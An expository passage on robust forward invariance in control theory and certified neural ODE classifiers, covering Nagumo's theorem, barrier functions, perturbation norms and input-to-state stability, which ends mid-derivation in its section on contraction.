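# Robust forward invariance under bounded input perturbations, in control and classification

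## Dynamical systems and sets that trajectories cannot leave

A dynamical system is a mathematical model of something that changes over time according to a fixed rule. A set of its states is forward invariant (or "positively invariant") if the system never leaves the set once inside it. Control engineers use this property to define safety. For example, if the set contains only states in which a robot is upright, forward invariance means that the robot never falls over. Machine learning researchers have since applied the idea to image classifiers, where the set contains the states that produce the correct label.

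Real systems face disturbances, and any model of them is an approximation, so engineers often need to know how much error a guarantee can tolerate (Livesay, 2025, *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*). Forward invariance is called robust if it holds under every disturbance up to a stated size. This definition builds on ordinary forward invariance, which assumes no disturbance.

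### States, inputs and trajectories

The state z is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment: for a pendulum, its angle and its angular velocity. The input x is whatever else the motion depends on, such as the pendulum's length. A differential equation ties them together:

dz/dt = f(z, x).

The vector field f assigns each state an arrow that gives the speed and direction in which the state moves. A trajectory is a curve z(t) whose velocity at each point equals the arrow there.

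A simple example has a single number z as its state and follows the rule dz/dt = −z. Its trajectories are z(t) = z(0)e^(−t), so a state that starts at 1 falls to about 0.37 after one unit of time and to less than 0.01 after five. If an input x sets the rate of decay, the rule becomes dz/dt = −xz. With x = 1 this is the original system, and with x = −1 the state grows instead of decaying.

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training neural networks to have forward invariance, defines a set S as forward invariant if z(t) ∈ S implies z(t′) ∈ S for every t′ ≥ t. Under dz/dt = −z, the interval from −1 to 1 is forward invariant. The interval from 1 to 2 is not, because a state that starts at 1.5 drops below 1 after about 0.41 units of time. Trajectories may enter a forward invariant set from outside, and they need not come to rest. For example, if trajectories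 in the plane circle the origin forever at constant radius, every disc centred on the origin is forward invariant.

Some trajectories do not exist for all later time. Under dz/dt = z², for example, a state that starts at 1 follows 1/(1 − t) and goes to infinity as t approaches 1. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires the state to stay in the set only for as long as the trajectory exists. If the set is closed and bounded and the vector field is reasonably smooth, a trajectory that cannot leave the set exists for all later time, because it cannot go to infinity.

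"Reasonably smooth" has an exact meaning here. The Euclidean norm ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b,

so that L is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two points. For g(z) = −5z it is 5. For g(z) = z² no single constant works on the whole line, but one exists on any bounded interval, and mathematicians then call the function locally Lipschitz. For a neural network, Huang and colleagues bound the constant by multiplying together the norms of the weight matrices, since each layer can stretch a difference by at most the norm of its matrix (the usual activation functions add no stretch of their own).

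The Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees exactly one trajectory through each starting state when the vector field is locally Lipschitz in the state. A Lipschitz constant in the input x bounds how much an error in x can change the direction or length of the field's vectors, and the margin condition for robust invariance later relies on this bound.

### Neural ODEs

An equation like the one above, whose only derivatives are with respect to time, is called an ordinary differential equation (ODE). In a neural ODE, all or part of f is a neural network.

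The idea grew out of residual networks, a common design for image recognition in which each layer adds a correction to its input: z_{k+1} = z_k + f_k(z_k). As Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations*, this update has the same form as the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. The method repeatedly takes a short time step Δt in the direction the equation gives at the current point, and a residual network is the case Δt = 1. As the steps shrink, the stack of layers becomes a continuum, with time in place of depth. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) made such models trainable by treating the equation solver as a black box and finding the gradients from a second differential equation, solved backwards in time.

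A proof about a neural ODE does not automatically carry over to a residual network that resembles it. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the distance between a residual network and its continuous counterpart, and this bound shrinks to zero with added layers only if the layers vary smoothly with depth.

Neural ODEs take two forms in this subject. In control, the physical system has known equations of motion, and a neural network computes the control from the state. The equations and the network together make up f, the input x stands for physical parameters such as masses and lengths, and t is real time. In the main test case of Huang and colleagues, a three-layer network controls a planar segway, which falls over without constant correction.

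In classification, x is an image and z is a list of n scores, one per class. Every score starts at 1/n, the state evolves up to a chosen time T, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Time plays the role of network depth. In the standard design, which *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) sets out, the image instead sets the starting state through a linear map, z(0) = Ax + b, and does not otherwise affect the motion. Noise in the image therefore moves the starting point. In FI-ODE, the starting point is fixed and the noise changes the dynamics, as an error in a mass or length does in a physical system, so one theory can cover both image noise and errors in physical parameters.

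### Nagumo's theorem

One can write down every trajectory of dz/dt = −z and check forward invariance directly, but nobody can do this for a segway with a neural controller. In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed how to settle forward invariance without solving the equation. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his German-language paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Ames and colleagues recount that others, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, independently rediscovered the result.

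A trajectory is continuous, so it can leave S only by passing through the boundary, where it moves in the direction of the arrow at that point. Intuitively, a trajectory that starts in S should stay there if no boundary arrow points out of S. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses a form of the theorem that assumes S is closed (it contains its own boundary) and each starting state has exactly one trajectory, defined for all time. Under these assumptions, S is forward invariant if and only if, at every boundary point z, the arrow f(z, x) lies in the tangent cone of S at z.

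The tangent cone makes "not pointing out" precise. A direction v belongs to it if short steps from z along v can end at a distance from S that is negligible compared with the length of the step. On a smooth stretch of boundary, these are the directions that point inward or run along the edge. At the corner of a square, they fill only a quarter of the plane. The circling system shows why directions along the edge have to count. Its arrow is tangent to the unit disc at the rim, and a trajectory that starts there follows the rim and never leaves the disc. A straight step of length s along the arrow lands outside the disc, but only by about s²/2, which becomes negligible relative to s as s shrinks.

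Nagumo's paper proves this in two parts, which separate the roles of the assumptions. If the vector field is only continuous, the boundary condition guarantees that at least one trajectory from each point of S stays in S for some time. Nagumo constructs this trajectory from chains of points in S, where each step nearly follows the vector field, and lets the step size go to zero. The limiting curve solves the equation, and it lies in S because S is closed.

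Even if one trajectory from a state stays in S, another from the same state may leave. Let S be the numbers z ≥ 0 and let dz/dt = −3|z|^(2/3). The arrow at the boundary point 0 has length zero, so it does not point out of S, and a state can remain at 0 forever. But z(t) = −t³ also starts at 0 and satisfies the equation, and it leaves S immediately. This is possible because the vector field is not Lipschitz near 0. Nagumo's sixth theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the arrows at each state outside S and at the nearest state in S differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the two states. The distance d from a trajectory to S then satisfies dd/dt ≤ Kd, so if d starts at zero it stays at zero, and every trajectory that starts in S remains there.

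### Sublevel sets and the gradient proviso

Tangent cones are awkward to compute. In practice engineers describe the set with a function V and a threshold c: the sublevel set {V ≤ c} contains all states at which V is at most c. The gradient ∇V, the vector of partial derivatives of V, points in the direction in which V rises fastest, which at the boundary means straight out of the set. By the chain rule, V changes along a trajectory at the rate dV/dt = ∇V · f. Nagumo's condition becomes

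∇V(z) · f(z, x) ≤ 0 wherever V(z) = c, provided that ∇V(z) ≠ 0 there.

For dz/dt = −z with V = z² and c = 1, the boundary consists of the points −1 and 1. The gradient of V is 2z, and its product with −z is −2z², which equals −2 at both points. Since this is negative, the interval is invariant, which matches the explicit solution.

Without the condition on the gradient, the test can pass a set that every trajectory leaves. Let V = z³, c = 0 and dz/dt = 1. The sublevel set is z ≤ 0, with its boundary at 0. The gradient 3z² is zero there, so ∇V · f = 0 whichever way the state moves, and the inequality holds. Yet the state moves right at constant speed, so a trajectory that starts at 0 leaves the set immediately. If the same set is described by V = z, then ∇V · f = 1 at the boundary, and the set correctly fails the test.

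Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, use the mirror image of this example to show that the assumption cannot simply be dropped. It is also easy to overlook. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier paper on control barrier functions relied on the assumption in its proof without stating it explicitly.

The proviso always holds for the most common choice in control, V = zᵀPz with P a positive definite matrix. The sublevel sets are then ellipsoids around the origin, and the gradient 2Pz vanishes only at the origin, where V = 0, so it is never zero on a boundary V = c with c > 0. A strict inequality also guarantees the proviso, since ∇V · f would be 0 wherever the gradient vanished. Nagumo's third theorem covers the strict case and requires neither the proviso nor unique trajectories.

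### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function is a non-negative V that does not increase along any trajectory, so ∇V · f ≤ 0 at all states in question, not only at a chosen boundary. Textbooks mostly use it to show that a given system settles towards an equilibrium. It also makes the set {V ≤ c} invariant for every c, because V cannot rise above c along a trajectory that starts in the set. Huang and colleagues reverse the usual order. They first choose V so that its sublevel sets have the shape they want to protect, then train the network until V behaves as a Lyapunov function for the resulting dynamics.

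For safety alone, a Lyapunov function is more than necessary, because it makes all of its sublevel sets invariant when only the outermost matters. For example, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant under dz/dt = 1 − z, and a state that starts at 0 rises towards 1 and never passes it. But V = z² increases along this trajectory, which leaves the smaller interval from −1/2 to 1/2 after about 0.69 units of time, so z² is not a Lyapunov function here. The function (z − 1)² is one, but its sublevel sets are centred on 1, so none of them is the interval from −1 to 1.

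Barrier functions relax the demand. A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the set to be kept, so h = c − V is a candidate for the sublevel set {V ≤ c}. The barrier inequality is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, it reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition again. In the interior it lets h fall, but at a rate that shrinks to nothing as the state nears the edge. With α(h) = kh for some k > 0, the inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt), so a state that starts strictly inside never even reaches the boundary. In the example just given, h = 1 − z² and dh/dt = −2z(1 − z). Adding h gives (1 − z)², which is never negative, so the barrier inequality holds with α(h) = h on the whole line.

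The theorem needs a condition only on the boundary, but *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes boundary-only conditions as difficult to implement. Konda and colleagues explain that a controller constrained only on the boundary, an infinitely thin set, may have to change its behaviour abruptly there, which makes it sensitive to errors in the model and the sensors. The barrier inequality also constrains the interior, so the controller can correct gradually as the state approaches the boundary. This added constraint is not very restrictive. Ames and colleagues state that for a closed and bounded set with a non-vanishing gradient on the boundary, any controller that keeps the set invariant satisfies the barrier inequality for some α.

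Konda and colleagues prove that if the barrier inequality holds at every state of the domain, outside S as well as inside, then S is invariant with no condition on the gradient. If the inequality holds only inside S, invariance can fail, as the cubic example shows. With h = −z³ and dz/dt = 1, every state in S satisfies dh/dt = −3h^(2/3), which meets the barrier inequality for a strictly increasing (but not Lipschitz) α, yet the state still leaves S. The wording of the barrier theorem in the appendix to FI-ODE does not rule out this case. This does not affect the classifier that Huang and colleagues build, which uses barriers to keep the n scores non-negative and summing to 1. They correct the network's output so that the rates of change add up to zero and each score obeys dz_i/dt ≥ −α(z_i). The barrier functions are then the scores themselves, whose gradients are never zero because each score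 is a single coordinate.

### Checking points instead of trajectories

Invariance can be tested by simulating the system from many states in S and checking whether any trajectory leaves. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding this in a proof. Solving the equation repeatedly takes a lot of computation, and every simulation stops at some finite time T, after which the state may still leave S. For example, suppose S is the set z ≤ 1 and dz/dt = 0.01. A simulation that starts at z = 0 and stops at T = 50 ends at z = 0.5, but the state would reach the boundary at t = 100 and then leave S. The boundary test detects this with one evaluation, since with V = z, ∇V · f at z = 1 is 0.01, which is positive.

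A condition on single points can cover unlimited time because f does not change with t. The arrow at a boundary state is the same whenever a trajectory arrives there, so one check covers every visit. (Nagumo's original theorem allows f to vary with time, in which case the condition must be checked across times as well as states.) Checking points instead of trajectories is even more useful under perturbations, because changes to the arrows are far easier to bound than the resulting changes to the trajectories.

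The method is stricter than simulation because it treats every state in S as a possible starting point, including states the system would never visit in use. If f points outward at a single boundary point, S is not invariant, even if the classifier always starts from equal scores and its trajectory never comes near that point. In two or more dimensions, the boundary usually has infinitely many points, so evaluating f at a finite sample of them does not prove invariance. Huang and colleagues cover the points in between by bounding how much ∇V · f can change from one sampled point to the next. Where the functions are simple enough, a Lipschitz constant gives that bound.

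## What makes forward invariance robust

Ordinary forward invariance assumes that the input x in dz/dt = f(z, x) is exactly right. Suppose instead that the true input is x + δ, where the perturbation δ is unknown except that its norm is at most ε. Huang and colleagues define a set S as robustly forward invariant if S is forward invariant for

dz/dt = f(z, x + δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, the definition reduces to ordinary forward invariance. A set that meets the definition for one ε also meets it for every smaller ε, because a smaller bound allows fewer perturbations.

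Some forward invariant sets are not robust to perturbations of any size. If trajectories circle the origin at constant radius, the unit disc is forward invariant, but Livesay shows that adding a constant push to the right, however weak, destroys the invariance. At the rightmost point of the disc's edge, the velocity was tangent to the edge, and the push turns it slightly outward. Under dz/dt = −z, by contrast, the velocity at every point on the edge has length 1 and points straight at the centre. A push of length 1 or less cannot turn it outward, so the disc is robustly invariant up to ε = 1.

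### Fixed and time-varying perturbations

In the definition of Huang and colleagues, δ is unknown but does not change during a run. This suits an error in a mass, but a gust of wind changes from moment to moment. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, therefore let the disturbance be a function of time. They require every trajectory that starts in S to stay there under every piecewise continuous δ(t) with values in a given closed and bounded set, such as the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. (Piecewise continuous means continuous apart from jumps, with finitely many jumps in any bounded stretch of time.)

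*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) expresses the same requirement using reachable sets. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can occupy at time t from some starting state in S under some allowed disturbance. S is robustly invariant if the reachable set lies inside S at every t ≥ 0.

Some systems move in steps, z_{k+1} = f(z_k, δ_k), with each δ_k in an allowed set W. Let f(S, W) stand for all states that one step can produce from a state in S and a perturbation in W. The definition is then a single inclusion:

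f(S, W) ⊆ S.

*Invariant Approximations of the Maximal Invariant Set* (Raković and Fiacchini, 2008) uses this definition for linear systems z_{k+1} = Az_k + δ_k, but with the term "invariant set", without "robust". In discrete time, it makes no difference whether δ stays fixed or changes between steps, because each allowed δ must take every state of S back into S in one step, and the next step then starts from S again.

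### Why the two definitions agree

The same is true in continuous time if S is closed and f is locally Lipschitz. Invariance under every time-varying δ implies invariance under every constant δ, since a constant δ is a special case. For the converse, suppose that S is invariant under every constant δ, and let δ(t) equal a until time 1 and b afterwards. The state is still in S at time 1 because S is invariant under a, and it remains in S afterwards because S is invariant under b. The same argument works for any number of jumps.

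For a perturbation δ(t) that varies continuously, the proof needs both directions of Nagumo's theorem, which says that S is invariant if and only if the velocity at every point of S lies in the tangent cone of S at that point. Since S is invariant for each fixed δ, the velocity f(z, x + δ) lies in the tangent cone at z for every z in S and every allowed δ. When δ(t) varies, the velocity at any moment is still f(z, x + δ) for some allowed δ, so it does not point out of S while the state is in S.

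The trajectory cannot drift out of S either, because Nagumo's bound on its distance d from S, dd/dt ≤ Kd, still holds. Near S, the same constant K works for every allowed perturbation δ because the allowed perturbations form a closed and bounded set.

A closed set S is robustly invariant if and only if f(z, x + δ) lies in the tangent cone to S at z for every z in S and every allowed δ. Livesay takes this test from a textbook by Blanchini and Miani. The test contains no time variable, so it is the same whether the perturbation is fixed or changes over time.

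The Lipschitz assumption matters here. Let S be the numbers z ≤ 0, let r = √z for positive z and r = 0 otherwise, and consider

dz/dt = max(0, r − |δ − r|).

For a fixed δ > 0, the velocity is zero until z exceeds δ²/4, so a state that starts at 0 stays there. For δ ≤ 0, the velocity is zero everywhere. S is therefore invariant for every fixed δ. But if δ varies with time as δ(t) = t/2, then z(t) = t²/4 is a solution that starts at 0 and leaves S immediately. The velocity is continuous in both z and δ, but it is not Lipschitz near z = 0.

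The tangent-cone test can also be too strict. In an example from *Infinitesimal Characterizations for Strong Invariance and Monotonicity for Non-Lipschitz Control Systems*, S contains only the point 0. The velocity at 0 can be anything from −1 to 1, and everywhere else the state moves towards 0 at speed 1. No trajectory can leave 0, so S is forward invariant, but it fails the test because every nonzero velocity available at 0 points out of S.

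The proof also assumes that the velocity depends only on the current state and the current perturbation. A digital controller breaks this assumption because it measures the state at regular sampling instants and holds its command constant between them. Raković, Fontes and Kolmanovsky (2017) study this case in *Reachability and Invariance for Linear Sampled-data Systems*, with disturbances that are also constant between samples. A set can then be invariant at the sampling instants without containing the state between them. For example, suppose the state rotates about the origin by a quarter turn per sampling period. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) maps onto itself at every sample, but a state that starts at (1, 1) is at (0, √2), outside the square, halfway through the period. Raković and colleagues therefore replace the single set with a family of sets, which can combine invariance at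 the samples with safety between them.

### Stability under changing perturbations

For stability, the difference between fixed and changing perturbations can be decisive. Consider a system in the plane with state (z₁, z₂):

dz₁/dt = −0.2z₁ − (1.5 − δ)z₂
dz₂/dt = (1.5 + δ)z₁ − 0.2z₂

At δ = −0.5 and δ = 0.5 its matrices are, with a semicolon between rows,

A₁ = [−0.2, −2; 1, −0.2] and A₂ = [−0.2, −1; 2, −0.2],

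a pair from *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026). For any fixed δ between these values, the function V = (1.5 + δ)z₁² + (1.5 − δ)z₂² satisfies dV/dt = −0.4V, so every trajectory spirals in to the origin.

The system now switches between the two matrices, using A₂ while z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and A₁ while their signs differ. It starts at (1, 0). Without the damping terms −0.2z₁ and −0.2z₂, a quarter turn under A₂ would follow the ellipse 2z₁² + z₂² = 2 to (0, √2). The quarter turn takes about 1.11 units of time, in which damping shrinks the state by a factor of 0.80, so the state reaches (0, 1.13). A quarter turn under A₁ then multiplies its distance from the origin by 1.13 again, taking it to (−1.28, 0). After a full turn the state is 1.64 times as far from the origin as it started, and after ten turns about 145 times as far.

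This does not contradict the equivalence for invariant sets. Each matrix has its own invariant ellipses, wide for A₁ and tall for A₂. If a closed and bounded set were invariant under both, the switching trajectory could not leave it either. But this trajectory grows without limit from every state except the origin, so with ε = 0.5 the only non-empty bounded set that qualifies is the origin itself. Smaller perturbations are harmless. With V = z₁² + z₂²,

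dV/dt = −0.4V + 4δz₁z₂ ≤ (2|δ| − 0.4)V,

so every disc around the origin is robustly invariant for ε up to 0.2.

Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, explains that a common Lyapunov function, a single V that decreases under every system, rules out such instability. Such a function must exist if stability holds uniformly over all switching patterns. Testing only simpler patterns is not enough to establish uniform stability. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs four matrices whose switched system is exponentially stable under every periodic pattern but not uniformly stable under arbitrary ones. Testing constant perturbations is enough, however, to establish the invariance of a given closed set.

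### One set for every perturbation

Robust invariance requires a single set S that is invariant for every perturbation δ. Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives a much weaker condition, that for each δ there is some invariant set, which may differ from one δ to the next.

The simplest example is dz/dt = −z + δ with |δ| ≤ ε. For a fixed δ the trajectories are

z(t) = δ + (z(0) − δ)e^(−t),

so the state approaches δ, and a state that starts at δ stays there. The single point {δ} is therefore an invariant set. But if ε > 0, no single point is invariant for all δ, because a state at rest under one value starts to move under any other.

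A single interval [−r, r] can be forward invariant for every perturbation δ with |δ| ≤ ε. At the right end the velocity is −r + δ, which is at most −r + ε, so it never points out of the interval if and only if r ≥ ε. The left end gives the same condition by symmetry, so [−r, r] is robustly invariant exactly when r ≥ ε.

The interval [−ε, ε] is the smallest non-empty closed set that is robustly invariant. Let S be any such set. With δ = ε, a trajectory from any state in S converges to ε, so S contains ε because it is closed. With δ = −ε, the trajectory that starts at ε moves down through every number between ε and −ε and converges to −ε, so S contains all of [−ε, ε].

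In this example, the smallest common set is simply the union of the individual resting points. In general it can be far larger. Take a weight on a spring, with position z₁ and velocity z₂:

dz₁/dt = z₂, dz₂/dt = −z₁ − 0.2z₂ + δ.

A constant force δ holds the weight at rest at position δ, never more than ε from the centre. But a force of strength ε that always pushes in the direction of motion builds up the swings until they approach 6.4ε. Any closed robustly invariant set must include these states as well. By the equivalence, this is so even if the definition mentions only constant forces, because every state that one force can reach counts as a starting state for the next. (Whether an error that never changes, such as a wrong mass, really calls for one common set is a separate question.)

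In discrete time there is an explicit formula for the smallest set. For z_{k+1} = Az_k + δ_k, Raković and Fiacchini give it as

W ⊕ AW ⊕ A²W ⊕ …,

where ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The formula requires A to be stable, so that the terms shrink, and W to be closed, bounded and convex and to contain zero. One coordinate of their example follows z_{k+1} = z_k/2 + δ_k with |δ_k| ≤ 1. The terms have half-widths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, so the smallest set is [−2, 2]. This shows at once which constraint sets C are feasible. If C is [−3, 3], all of C is robustly invariant, since one step from 3 leads to at most 2.5. If C is [−1.5, 1.5], it contains no non-empty robustly invariant set, because none is small enough to fit.

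One can also look for the largest robustly invariant set inside C. It always exists, though it may be empty, because any union of robustly invariant sets is robustly invariant. Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn (2012), in *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems*, call it the invariance kernel. For systems in the plane with one disturbance, they show that the kernel's boundary consists of pieces of trajectories of two "extremal" vector fields, so the kernel can be computed.

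A single bound ε must also work for every starting state. In Livesay's example, dz/dt = (0, 1) and S is the region on or above the parabola z₂ = z₁². Every state in S can withstand a small enough perturbation for a short time. But the parabola gets steeper further out, and at the boundary point (a, a²) with a > 0, any push to the right stronger than 1/(2a) sends the state out of S. With a push of 0.1, this happens wherever a > 5. Any positive ε fails far enough along the boundary, so S is not robustly invariant for any ε > 0.

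### How the norm shapes the guarantee

The number ε has a definite meaning only together with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest entry. In d dimensions they satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

In d dimensions, the perturbations with ℓ∞ norm at most ε form a cube with sides of length 2ε. Those with ℓ2 norm at most ε form a ball that just fits inside the cube. The cube's corners are √d times as far from the center as the ball's surface. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

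Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. Huang and colleagues certify their classifier on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ2 bound of 0.141. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a perturbation of this length can change one value by about 36 steps, or all values equally by about two-thirds of a step. An ℓ∞ bound of one step would allow every value to change by a full step, which exceeds the ℓ2 bound, but would rule out the 36-step change to a single value. Neither guarantee therefore implies the other.

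Physical parameters also come in different units, so a single absolute bound treats them unevenly. The segway equations that Huang and colleagues use contain eleven uncertain constants, ranging from 1.2 to 234.5. A bound of 0.024 on every constant would be 2% of the smallest but only 0.01% of the largest, while a bound of 4.69 would be 2% of the largest but could change the sign of the smallest. Huang and colleagues instead allow each constant to be off by up to 2% of its nominal value. This is equivalent to dividing each error by that value, which removes the units, and applying an ℓ∞ bound of 0.02 to the results.

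The resulting set is a box, which includes the case where all eleven constants are off by the full 2% at once. An ℓ2 bound of 0.02 on the same relative errors would exclude this case, since eleven equal errors could then be at most 0.6% each. The box also allows each error to vary independently. If one wrong mass changes several constants together, the box includes combinations that no real segway could have, and the guarantee is stronger than it needs to be.

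### Where the perturbation enters

The effect of a perturbation also depends on which part of the system it changes. For example, a controller might set the rate of change of a number z to −kz, where the gain k > 0 determines how strongly the controller pushes z toward zero.

If an outside force adds δ to the velocity, then dz/dt = −kz + δ, and [−r, r] is robustly invariant exactly when r ≥ ε/k. Doubling the gain k therefore halves the smallest robustly invariant interval. If the error is in the measurement instead, the controller receives z + δ, so dz/dt = −k(z + δ). The condition is then r ≥ ε for any gain, because a higher gain also amplifies the measurement error.

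An error in the gain gives dz/dt = −(k + δ)z. Its effect is proportional to z, so the size of the interval no longer matters. If ε ≤ k, every interval [−r, r] is robustly invariant. If ε > k, no interval with r > 0 is robustly invariant, because k + δ can be negative, which makes the state grow.

Harapanahalli and colleagues keep measurement errors separate from other disturbances in the same way. Their system is dz/dt = f(z, N(z + v), w), where N is the neural network controller, v is the measurement error and w is a disturbance. To account for v, they bound the network's output over a range of states extended on each side by the largest measurement error.

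In Huang and colleagues' image classifier, the perturbation reaches the dynamics through a network g, which maps the image x to a vector g(x). The model adds this vector to a linear function of the state, and further layers compute the velocity from the sum. Huang and colleagues build g to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so image noise of norm ε shifts g(x) by at most ε, however the noise is spread over the pixels. The image stays the same while the state evolves, so classification needs only the definition with fixed δ. Because this definition agrees with the one for time-varying δ, a proof of robust invariance would also cover noise that changed during the computation.

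## How robust invariance differs from stability, reachability and controlled invariance

Control theory has several other ways to say that a system tolerates disturbances. Some help to prove robust invariance, but none is equivalent to it. Robust invariance concerns one set S and one bound ε, and requires only that no trajectory leaves S.

### Stability

An equilibrium is a state where the velocity is zero. It is stable if trajectories stay within any chosen distance of it, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start nearby also converge to it.

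A robustly invariant set can have an unstable equilibrium at its centre. Consider the interval [−1.2, 1.2] under

dz/dt = z − z³ + δ.

At the right end the velocity is 1.2 − 1.728 + δ = −0.528 + δ, which does not point outward if δ ≤ 0.528. The same holds at the left end by symmetry, so the interval is robustly invariant up to ε = 0.528. But when δ = 0 the origin is unstable. The velocity near it is roughly z, so a state that starts at 0.01 moves away and converges to 1.

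Conversely, stability does not make a given set invariant, even without perturbations. Take the system

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 10z₂, dz₂/dt = −z₂.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but the one that starts at (0, 1) has z₁(t) = 10te^(−t), so it is 3.7 from the origin after one unit of time. The unit disc is therefore not forward invariant, although every trajectory eventually enters it and stays there. The same can happen under disturbances, as *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances* (2018) shows. The trajectories in that paper eventually enter and stay in a set that is not invariant, and the paper identifies a smaller set of starting states from which the system never leaves the larger set.

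Asymptotic stability guarantees that some sets are robustly invariant for small ε. Grüne (2004) recalls in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property* that if every trajectory converges to a stable equilibrium, there is a Lyapunov function V with ∇V · f < 0 everywhere except at the equilibrium. On the boundary of a sublevel set of V, ∇V · f has a largest value because the boundary is closed and bounded. This value is negative, so a small enough perturbation cannot make it positive.

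*Stability and stabilization* describes a system that is stable without input but goes to infinity in finite time under the constant input 1. The equation dz/dt = −z + (z² + 1)δ behaves this way. When δ = 1, the velocity is z² − z + 1, which is never below 3/4, and a state that starts at 0 reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time. The interval [−1, 1] is still robustly invariant up to ε = 0.5, because when |δ| ≤ 0.5 the velocity at the right end, −1 + 2δ, is never positive and the velocity at the left end, 1 + 2δ, is never negative.

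Robust stability requires the equilibrium to remain asymptotically stable under every allowed perturbation. This makes sense only if the perturbation does not move the equilibrium. An error δ in the gain keeps the equilibrium at the origin, since dz/dt = −(k + δ)z is zero there for any δ, but a constant outside force δ moves it, since dz/dt = −z + δ comes to rest at z = δ.

### Input-to-state stability

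Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability in 1989, and it covers perturbations that move the equilibrium. A system has this property if there are functions β and γ such that

‖z(t)‖ ≤ β(‖z(0)‖, t) + γ(ε)

for every starting state, every ε and every perturbation δ(t) with norm at most ε. The function β grows with the starting distance, is zero when that distance is zero, and falls to zero over time. The gain γ increases from γ(0) = 0. In the words of *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024), β describes the "transient behavior", while γ measures how far from the origin the perturbation can hold the state in the long run.

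An input-to-state stable system has a bounded robustly invariant set for every ε. One such set consists of all the states that the system can reach from the origin under allowed perturbations. It is bounded because β is zero for a trajectory that starts at the origin, so every state in the set lies within γ(ε) of the origin. It is robustly invariant because any trajectory that continues from one of these states extends a trajectory from the origin, and so stays in the set.

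This set may be too large to be useful. The system dz/dt = −z + δ is input-to-state stable, but with ε = 2 its smallest robustly invariant set, [−ε, ε], does not fit in the constraint set [−1, 1]. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* explains that the theory is deliberately about whether a gain exists, not its exact value.

A bound can also be too loose to prove that an invariant set is invariant. The same system satisfies |z(t)| ≤ |z(0)|e^(−t) + ε. If the state starts at ε, the right-hand side is 2ε at t = 0, so the bound does not rule out the state leaving [−ε, ε].

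Grüne's version of the theory gives sharper sets because it uses a function V that decreases whenever V exceeds γ(‖δ‖), so every sublevel set {V ≤ c} with c > γ(ε) is robustly invariant. It can still miss some invariant sets. For dz/dt = −z³ + δ, Grüne takes V = |z| and obtains the gain (4ε/3)^(1/3), which is about 1.10 for ε = 1. The interval [−1.05, 1.05] is also robustly invariant, since 1.05³ is more than 1, but the gain only establishes invariance for intervals [−c, c] with c above about 1.10. Grüne uses only three quarters of the restoring term z³ to offset the perturbation and keeps the rest to guarantee a speed of convergence, which invariance does not require.

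Robust invariance also does not imply input-to-state stability. Sontag gives the example dz/dt = −arctan z + δ. The interval [−2, 2] is robustly invariant up to ε = arctan 2, or about 1.11. But arctan z never exceeds π/2, so under a constant δ = 2 the state grows without limit. The system satisfies a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability, which bounds the state by the accumulated size of the perturbation instead of its peak. If a perturbation never dies out, its accumulated size grows without limit, so the bound also grows and eventually gives no useful limit on the state.

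When a system has constraints, proofs often establish robust invariance before stability. *Deadbeat Robust Model Predictive Control* (2023), a paper on controllers that repeatedly plan ahead, first shows that a region is robustly invariant and then proves input-to-state stability on it. Without invariance, a perturbation could push the state out of the region where the stability estimate holds.

### Contraction

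A system is contracting at rate c > 0 if any two trajectories with the same input approach each other at least this fast:

‖z_a(t) − z_b(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct)‖z_a(0) − z_b(0)‖.

Comparing the rates of change of both sides at t = 0 gives, for any two states a and b,

(a − b)ᵀ(f(a, x) − f(b, x)) ≤ −c‖a − b‖².

Now let z* be an equilibrium for the unperturbed input x, so f(z*, x) = 0, and let f have Lipschitz constant L in the input. Write r = ‖z − z*‖ for the distance of a perturbed trajectory from z*. Then

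r dr/dt = (z − z*)ᵀf(z, x + δ)
= (z − z*)ᵀ(f(z, x) − f(z*, x)) + (z − z*)ᵀ(f(z, x + δ) − f(z, x)).

Contraction limits the unperturbed part to at most −cr². The Lipschitz constant limits the part due to δ to at most Lεr. Dividing by r gives

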